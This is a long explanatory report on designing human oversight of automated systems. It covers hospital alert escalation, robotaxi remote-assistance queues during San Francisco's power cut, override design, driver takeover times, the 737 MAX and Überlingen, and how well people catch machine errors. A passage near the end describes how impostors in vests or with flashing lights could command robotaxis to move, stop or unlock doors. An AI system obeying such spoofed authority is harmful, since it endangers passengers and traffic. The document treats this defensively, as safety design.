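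The share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this figure also needs careful interpretation. There were 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the true numbers similar, so AI support probably found cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding them early helps some women but leads to unnecessary treatment for others. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers (ductal carcinoma in situ), which are the least likely to become dangerous.

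MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can safely use an AI score to decide which cases need a second reader. It can't show how much of the extra detection came from that rule, because the radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks. All the readings took place at one centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

The trial also did not test clearing women automatically, since at least one radiologist read every examination. Automatically clearing scores of 1 to 7 would have saved about 30,500 readings but missed the six cancers found in that group. By the formula for the lower limit, this is worth doing only if missing one cancer is no worse than doing about 5,000 extra readings, which would take a radiologist about 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Most people would probably consider missing a cancer worse than that and keep the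 radiologist.

### Writing the rule down

A usable escalation rule names the trigger, the recipient, the information passed on, the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers. For the hypothetical hospital, with a desk nurse who misses 20% of deteriorations, it could look like this:

| Trigger | Recipient | Information | Deadline | If no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from 1.3% to 17% | Desk nurse | Latest readings with times, then the score | 10 minutes | Ward alarm if the risk is above 5%, otherwise wait for the next score |
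| Risk above 17%, or alarm from the desk nurse | Patient's nurse | Score, recent changes and latest readings | 10 minutes | Doctor on call, then rapid response team |
| Sensors disagree, or a reading is unlike the training data | Patient's nurse | The doubtful readings, without a score | 10 minutes | Nurse in charge of the ward |
| Patient, relative or nurse asks for help | Doctor on call | What the person noticed | 10 minutes | Rapid response team |

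A trigger should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether a patient meets it. "Risk above 17%" is specific enough, but "high risk" isn't. If a patient meets several triggers at once, each should alert its own recipient, so that a doubtful sensor reading doesn't delay a relative's call for help.

An escalation rule should send cases to a role that someone fills on every shift, because a named doctor will sometimes be away. The rule can also require experience. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read an examination alone.

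The information should include the reason for the escalation. If the sensors disagree, for example, a nurse who is told so will check them. A nurse who sees only a risk of 0.004% may go back to other work. The desk nurse gets the readings before the score so that they can form their own view first, just as the Swedish radiologists looked at the images before turning on the marks.

If the desk nurse doesn't answer, the only remaining choices are silence and an alarm, so the single threshold of 5% applies again.

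The hospital can set the deadlines for answering an alarm by working backwards from when the patient needs treatment. Suppose a patient needs treatment within an hour of entering the review band, and the rapid response team takes 10 minutes to arrive and another 15 to start treatment. That leaves 35 minutes for staff to answer the alarm. If the desk nurse, the patient's nurse and the doctor on call each have 10 minutes, an alarm that none of them answers reaches the team after 30. Adding a fourth person with the same deadline would make the treatment five minutes late.

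## Staffing the escalation path for the worst day

Each escalated case takes someone's time, so an escalation rule also determines how many people the organisation needs. In the hypothetical hospital, the desk nurse reviewed 726 of every 10,000 assessments. If the hospital makes 10,000 assessments a day and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take about 36 hours a day. That requires two nurses at the desk day and night, or about nine full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. With only one nurse, unread charts would pile up and many reviews would miss the ten-minute deadline. Two nurses are enough only if the cases arrive fairly evenly.

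### What a shared cause does to a queue

Suppose 20 people answer requests for help from a company's driverless taxis. Each can answer one request a minute, and 12 normally arrive each minute. If the cars ask independently of one another, only about one request in 40 has to wait, usually for a few seconds. The staff are busy 60% of the time, and a manager looking for savings might conclude that there are too many.

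Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights, and 30 requests arrive each minute for half an hour.

| At the end of the half hour | |
|---|---|
| Requests received | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Requests answered | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| Requests waiting | 300 |
| Wait for the newest request | 300 ÷ 20 = 15 minutes |
| Time to clear the backlog once arrivals return to 12 a minute | 300 ÷ (20 − 12) = about 38 minutes |

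The half-hour surge causes delays for more than an hour. About 1,350 requests have to wait, for seven and a half minutes on average.

If requests were always independent, an average half hour would bring 360, and chance would hardly ever push the number above 420. The power cut brings 900. The company can't predict this from ordinary days' data, which show only how often cars need help separately. To plan for the worst day, it has to work out which single event could make many cars need help at once, and how many cars that event would reach. This matters more as the fleet grows, because random variation in independent requests partly cancels out in a larger fleet, while a power cut that affects twice as many cars produces twice as many requests.

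The calculation may also be too optimistic. Unusual situations can take longer to assess, and if each request took two minutes, the 20 staff couldn't keep up even with the normal 12 a minute. Cars waiting for an answer can also block others, which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of San Francisco's power cut. He suggested that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

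### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests faster than agents could answer them.

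Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

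Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority both described the figure as more than 1,500 cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

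The city's account focuses on the emergency services. Its 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo says that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The city counts at least 63 retrievals. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that he had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the roads, and that the company complied (quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

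Passengers had trouble getting through as well. One told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out of the car. The same power cut had overloaded remote assistance, the emergency hotline and customer support.

In January, Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, took responsibility for the communication failures. The two accounts are mostly compatible. The cars handled most dark signals, and most of the cars that stopped eventually moved on. But a car that waits a few minutes in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance, and a high average success rate is a poor measure of that harm.

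Waymo hasn't said how many remote agents were answering the cars on the evening of the power cut. KQED reported that Waymo "employs 70 remote operators", but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 as the number on duty worldwide at any given time. For a fleet of 3,000, that is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks. These figures date from February.

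By a rough calculation, 70 agents could fall behind during a blackout in one city. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars in the blackout each asked for help once every five minutes, they would send 160 requests a minute, not counting requests from other cities.

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. It told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline dispatchers further and begun sorting problems by priority, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

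Two later events had other causes. After the 4 July fireworks, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service after several cars stopped at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither report shows that remote assistance was overloaded, but both events show that one cause can still strand many cars, and a fix for dark signals doesn't help with floods.

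### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help.

His office published the companies' replies in one document, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. May Mobility argued that companies measure these sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the frequency a trade secret in its letter, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. May Mobility's objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank companies, but a city checking whether one company has enough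 staff still needs the number, because the workload is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes.

The inquiry also found that only Waymo uses agents overseas. About half of them work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and deal with the police. It also argued that network quality affects delay more than distance does, since its two US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

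The report compares these delays, known as latency, which is the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent:

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | not reported |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | not reported |
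| Zoox | not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not reported | not reported |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote advice. The companies reply that the vehicle does the driving and can reject unsafe or outdated advice, although a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. Latency matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

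An extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a car waiting at a dark signal. The 15-minute wait in the worked example is 3,600 times as long as Waymo's overseas delay. The refusal to disclose how often requests occur therefore matters more for staffing than the delay does. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and said he was working on legislation.

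### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless vehicles to run a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services. The law, reproduced by FindLaw, requires calls to be answered within 30 seconds by a person who knows where the vehicles are and what they are doing. That person must be able to stop a vehicle, move it as directed, or let an official at the scene move it. Officials can also order a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

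No company appears to have published its answering times since the rule took effect, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is being met. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can't renew or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies, but that certification isn't a measurement of answering times. Answering a call also doesn't guarantee that the car will move.

The rule leaves almost no room for a shared queue. If 20 people together answer 20 requests a minute, a request with ten ahead of it waits 30 seconds, and the surge in the worked example creates that backlog in one minute. A company therefore needs people who answer only the emergency line. A small separate team could handle even 31 calls in an evening, unless many other officials were calling too.

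DMV rules from April 2026 require companies to report vehicles that get stuck in traffic lanes, and whether several got stuck at once. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department can also order a company to run fewer cars. But a stop counts under the rules only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Over 96% of the 1,593 stops in the power cut would not have counted, even if a car blocked an intersection for ten minutes before an agent answered.

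In July, NHTSA also told robotaxi companies to make changes by the end of the month to keep their cars out of first responders' way (KFBK News Radio, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). California has since announced penalties for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Thirty minutes is a long time at a fire, so getting cars moved sooner will depend mostly on the answering rule.

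### Why automating more has a limit

One way to shorten a queue is to let the software decide more cases alone. Wang and Rachev use a model to recommend doing this as the backlog grows, and they also show when it stops working.

In one model, each case has a risk score. A person reviews the case if the risk of leaving it to the software outweighs the combined burden of the review and the delay it adds for other cases. The software's reliability can drift, meaning that changed conditions cause it to make more mistakes at the same score. More cases should then go to people if the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

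A power cut can cause drift and congestion at the same time. Pedestrians and drivers behave less predictably when traffic signals are out, so cars are more likely to need help when agents have the least time to give it.

A safety limit restricts how far the company can relieve the queue. If the company caps the expected harm from cases that the software decides alone, every case above a certain risk score has to go to a person, however long the queue is. This sets a minimum workload:

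minimum human workload = cases per minute × share of cases above the permitted risk score

Suppose the software makes 100 decisions a minute, and the safety limit requires people to check 12% of them in normal conditions and 30% during drift. If drift occurs a tenth of the time, the required work averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 30 = 13.8 cases a minute, which 20 staff can handle. If drift occurred more than 44% of the time, the average would exceed the 20 cases a minute that the staff can check. Wang and Rachev prove that, whatever thresholds the company chose, either the queue would then grow without end or the software would decide cases that the safety limit reserves for people. The company would have to hire more staff or take on fewer cases.

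When people could get hurt while they wait, staffing for the average load isn't enough. At 13.8 cases a minute, the queue always clears eventually, but half an hour of drift still causes a 15-minute wait. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired, so the real limit is probably lower.

Wang and Rachev tested their policy in a simulation of content moderation with five reviewers, and it cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. That comparison is generous, because the fixed threshold left the reviewers almost idle. A policy that responded only to the backlog did nearly as well on cost, though responding to drift as well reduced severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. (They give the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five people at 1.2 tasks each can handle only 6. The proof doesn't depend on this figure.)

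Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals in San Francisco, so the company may have been able to automate more. But agents may have confirmed some of those crossings, so we can't conclude from the count alone that crossing without confirmation is equally safe.

### What helps, and what it costs

The worked example can be used to compare the main remedies:

| Change | Longest wait | Main cost |
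|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | Stalled cars |
| 30 staff at all times | about 1 minute | 50% more staff, busy 40% of the time on a normal day |
| 10 reserve staff join after 10 minutes | about 3 minutes | Paying and training people to be on call |
| Cars ask a third less often during the surge | about 1 minute | Nobody checks those decisions |
| Fewer cars, so that requests return to 12 a minute after 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Lost trips and stranded passengers |

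(The one-minute waits come from chance variation in when requests arrive.)

A reserve costs less than a permanently larger staff, but reserve staff have to start work within minutes. Waymo's new alert could help, since almost an hour passed in December between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. Reserve staff also need regular practice. Waymo says agents must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it, so the company can't simply borrow people from another department.

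Zoox already reduces the number of available robotaxis when its agents are too busy, according to its letter. Waymo said it also reduced its fleet as the storm approached in November, before the flood (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026)). Reducing the fleet works best with a forecast. A power cut comes without one, and the cars already on the road still need help getting off it. Passengers may also have few alternatives, since the December power cut disrupted the city's trains and light rail too.

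Sorting requests by urgency costs less, but it makes the less urgent ones wait longer. A car in front of a fire station should come before one in a car park, and a car blocking five others should come before those five. An agent could also give a single answer to all the cars approaching the same dark traffic signal. That would save a lot of work, but a mistake would affect all of them.

A company can test these measures by rehearsing them. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, proposes that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A useful exercise would overload remote assistance, the hotline and the retrieval crews at once, and measure how long the last caller waits.

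A hospital can't send patients away when its software fails, but it can spread the work among more staff. If the laboratory feed fails and staff have to score 300 patients by hand, at four minutes each, the task takes 20 hours of staff time. Two nurses at the central desk would need ten hours, while 60 nurses on the wards would need 20 minutes, although each would be taking that time from other patients.

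## Designing the override: who prevails and how much time they have

Even if a company has enough staff to answer every call, it still has to give them a way to change what the system does. The designer of an override has to decide who may use it, in which direction it works, what control people use, how long it lasts and whether the system may refuse it.

A hospital could let anyone on the ward call the rapid response team, since an unnecessary call only wastes a trip. But because a patient can die if someone cancels an alarm by mistake, the hospital could let only a nurse who has just seen the patient cancel one.

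The best override control is usually one that people reach for by instinct. A frightened driver presses the brake or grabs the wheel, so those movements should override the automation without a menu or a special button. If the control is too sensitive, a knee against the steering wheel can switch the automation off by accident, so carmakers require a minimum force.

Designers can easily overlook how long an override should last. If a cancelled alarm stayed silent until the patient went home, it could not warn staff of a deterioration the next night. The hospital could let the cancellation lapse after a few hours, or as soon as the patient's score rises further. An order to stop a vehicle should instead last until someone with authority lifts it.

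Some systems can also limit or block human input. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, lets the driver override the system at any time, but allows the car to weaken or block an input that would cause an imminent collision. Airbus airliners similarly limit how far a pilot can raise the nose in normal operation. Such limits make sense when a person's mistake could kill within seconds and the system's measurements are reliable. If a faulty sensor triggers one, though, nobody can correct the error.

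### Before, during or after the action

People can override a system at three points, and the choice matters most when nobody responds.

| Form of override | If nobody responds | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The system does nothing | Irreversible actions, when there is time to ask |
| Veto during the action | The system carries on | Urgent actions that do little harm if they are wrong |
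| Stop or reversal afterwards | The action stands | Actions that people can undo cheaply |

Suppose a nurse always judges alarms correctly but reaches only 80% of them in time. Setting A raises 160 true alarms and 980 false ones. If the rapid response team comes only when the nurse approves, 32 true alarms go unanswered. If one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, those misses are as bad as 608 false alarms. If the team comes unless the nurse cancels, it answers every true alarm and makes 196 unnecessary trips, so giving the nurse a veto is much better than requiring approval.

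The answer changes if the same alarms start the drug that can cause severe bleeding, because giving it wrongly does as much harm as 20 false alarms. The 196 mistakes would then do as much harm as 3,920 false alarms, and the hospital should require approval. A faster nurse would reduce both losses in the same proportion, so the response rate doesn't affect whether a veto or approval is better. If the nurse judges correctly, a veto is better exactly when the system would be right to act with nobody there.

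Letting a person reverse a decision after the system has made it works for small decisions, such as the order in which a doctor sees patients on the next round. It's useless for emergency braking, because the car will have stopped or been hit from behind before anyone can judge the decision.

### Adding up the seconds

A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the system to respond < time to harm

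Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a crash that blocks its lane, and asks the driver to take over seven seconds before it would get there. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used these figures in a driving simulator. The car is 194 metres away when it makes the request. If it keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the driver's delay determines how hard the braking has to be:

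| Time until the driver brakes | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 83 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 28 m | 13.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide |

Regulation 157 defines a collision risk as imminent when avoiding it requires braking of at least 5 m/s². The risk is therefore already imminent when a driver who needs five seconds to respond begins to act, and a driver who needs six can only swerve or reduce the force of the impact.

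The first row is close to the average driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, but individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand. Times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators. An engineer should allow enough time for a slow driver, since about half of drivers will take longer than a typical time.

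*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) divides a driver's takeover into noticing the request, interpreting it, looking back at the road, choosing an action, intervening and steadying the car. Drivers can react quickly and still brake abruptly or swerve because they haven't yet worked out what is happening. Long, dull stretches of automated driving also make people sleepy, so the paper's experiment began with 20 minutes of monotony. Many simulator studies may therefore test drivers who are more alert than a commuter would be.

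Driver assistance that needs constant supervision may not issue a takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) had to time many takeovers from the moment the automation switched off, because the drivers had intervened unprompted. There is no upper limit on how long such a driver might take to notice a problem. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the operator looked up about one second before the impact.

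Regulation 157 does not rely on the driver reacting quickly. When the car issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over, it also switches off any built-in display the driver is using for something else. Until the driver takes over, the car must keep driving safely and make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. The driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, the fallback for when no one takes over. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in that time. *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), part of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, similarly defines a transition period that begins with the demand and ends at the deadline for the person to take control.

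If a person needs more time to intervene than is available, the company can't count them as a safeguard. The system has to warn earlier, drive more slowly or respond by itself. Having enough time shows only that a person could intervene, so the company still has to measure whether people notice the system's errors.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The safety of Boeing's 737 MAX depended on pilots quickly overriding its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It read that angle from one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

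On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

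Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Certification rules allow a major failure at most once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the rules forbid designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, correct it with the normal controls and, if it persisted, switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report gives the assumed reaction time as four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

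The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the pilots' response without simulating a failed sensor. In the real failure, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had therefore measured how quickly pilots responded to one problem, while the accident crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered. The pilots' manuals also didn't explain MCAS before the first crash.

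The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They took more than three minutes to switch off the motor, and landed safely. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the pilots knew about MCAS and switched off the motor about 35 seconds after it first activated. By then the aircraft was flying so fast, with its nose trimmed so far down, that they couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

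The crews' responsibility is disputed. The NTSB told the Ethiopian investigators that the pilots could have recovered by following the existing procedures, which include controlling the aircraft's speed. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify Boeing's hazard rating, which depended on almost every crew responding correctly within seconds. Two of the three crews that faced the fault in service lost their aircraft.

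Before the MAX could fly again, the Federal Aviation Administration required changes to MCAS and more training. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep angle it detects, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. These changes give the crew more time and a stronger override.

### Überlingen and the rule about whom to obey

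On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, because one crew followed a Swiss air traffic controller's instruction and the other followed an automated one. The aircraft had been approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The controller, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend.

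Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems (TCAS) on both aircraft issued their own instructions. The two systems exchange signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

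The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by then, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev would probably also have missed the Boeing by climbing. Either instruction could have prevented the accident if both crews had followed the same source.

Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an addition. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS. In late 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it, and stall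 and ground warnings take priority over it. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop giving that crew conflicting instructions.

The machine has priority here because it measures the distance between the aircraft about once a second and coordinates both manoeuvres, while the controller's radar updates more slowly and the controller has to speak to each crew in turn. The designers also allowed for human reaction time, assuming that pilots start to respond within about five seconds. MCAS, by contrast, relied on a single unchecked sensor and did not coordinate with anyone. The two cases support different priorities, but both show that designers need to decide who has priority before an emergency and tell everyone involved.

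### Police officers, road crews and strangers

Police officers and road workers have authority over a driverless car but cannot brake it themselves. They direct it with gestures, cones, signs and flashing lights, which the car has to recognise as commands that override its own plan.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists 13 times that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing the ramps. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given higher priority to avoiding other hazards. It changed the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

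The problem came back, with Waymo reporting eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. The Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past, and the police blocked it.

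California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* that the "recurring incursions" were an imminent hazard and had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. The company also stopped its freeway service in other states and said that nobody had been hurt. That is weak reassurance, because even if one entry in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of no collisions in 11 entries.

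On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned cars that stopped for an officer's hand signal but didn't stay stopped. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer before its view of the officer was briefly blocked. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this problem on 6 November. NHTSA (2026) has a report of a similar collision in Austin in May, in which a Waymo stopped where police were directing traffic, moved off when the cross traffic cleared, and collided with another car at 8 mph.

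A car that has been ordered to stop must stay stopped even after it loses sight of the person who gave the order, and even when its software has a reason to move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. The software had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo corrected that priority in November 2025. Fixing this one conflict between rules evidently didn't make the cars reliable around school buses, since Claims Journal reported that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the correction.

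A robotaxi that obeys anyone who waves at it could be misused. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A thief could stop a car and trap its passenger, or someone in a yellow vest could send it into cross traffic. Human drivers can also be fooled this way, but they differ in how suspicious they are, while a trick that works on one robotaxi could work on the whole fleet.

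The threshold formula shows why a car should need more certainty to obey some commands than others. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order to stop is 50 times as bad as stopping for an impostor. The car should then obey if there is more than a 2% chance that the order is genuine (1 ÷ 51). If driving through a red light for an impostor is 20 times as bad as keeping a real officer waiting, the car should be more than 95% sure (20 ÷ 21) before it goes, and it should still check for cross traffic.

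An emergency may not allow time to check identities. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a car that blocked responders for more than three minutes while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. It would be better to move the car first and check identification afterwards, since moving aside for an impostor usually does little harm.

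Police in Atlanta have written instructions for dealing with Waymo's cars. Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six Page Playbook for Reining in Waymo Robotaxis* (2026) reports that the cars should pull over for flashing emergency lights, unlock their doors and lower their windows so that an officer can talk to a Waymo representative. A car needs little proof of identity before pulling over but more before unlocking its doors, because anyone can buy flashing lights and there may be a passenger inside.

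A company could set the rules by command:

| Command | Who may give it | Check before obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or stay out of a lane | Anyone who seems to be directing traffic, or cones and signs | None |
| Move aside for an emergency vehicle | Anyone who seems to be a responder | The path is clear |
| Drive through a red light | Police or road crew | Strong visual evidence, or a remote agent's confirmation, and a clear path |
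| Unlock the doors or hand over control | Police or fire service | A code issued in advance, or confirmation by the emergency dispatcher |

On a freeway, "stop" should normally mean slowing down and leaving the traffic lanes, because a car stopped in one is itself a hazard. A remote agent could use the codes in the last row to confirm an officer's identity in seconds, if the company and the local emergency services had set them up beforehand.

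## Measuring whether people catch the system's errors

A nurse or a remote agent can have enough time and full authority to override a system and still not notice that it is wrong. Companies and hospitals often count such a person as a second layer of protection and multiply the system's miss rate by the person's, which usually underestimates how often errors get past both.

### Why the miss rates don't simply multiply

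Suppose 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate. The software misses 10% of them, and a nurse working alone would miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the nurse misses 20 of the 100 patients that the software missed, so together they miss 2%. If the nurse misses 70 of those 100, together they miss 7%. In general:

joint miss rate = machine's miss rate × share of the machine's misses that the person also misses

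A hospital can't tell from the nurse's overall miss rate which of the two results it will get. A nurse who misses 70 of the 100 patients the software misses and 130 of the other 900 still misses 20% overall.

Both results also assume that one warning is enough. If the nurse can cancel alarms and wrongly cancels 5% of the 900 true ones, another 45 patients get no help. Together with the 70, that makes 115, more than the software would have missed on its own.

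Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI of modest accuracy is valuable because it doesn't get tired or distracted. A person who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI that spots 70% would together overlook only 6%. If the person were tired and spotted only half, the two would overlook 15%, compared with 50% for the person alone. Radpour calculated these figures rather than measuring them, and accepts that they hold only if the person's errors and the AI's are largely unrelated.

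People and models can make related errors because some cases are hard for both. In six New York emergency departments, triage nurses and a model each predicted which of 46,912 visits would end in a hospital admission. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses identified 64.8% of the admissions and the model 70.8%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 10% of admissions. Yet combining their predictions brought no improvement, probably because much of what decides an admission isn't known at triage.

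### What people do when the machine is wrong

A person's errors can also be related to the machine's because the machine's output changes what the person thinks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

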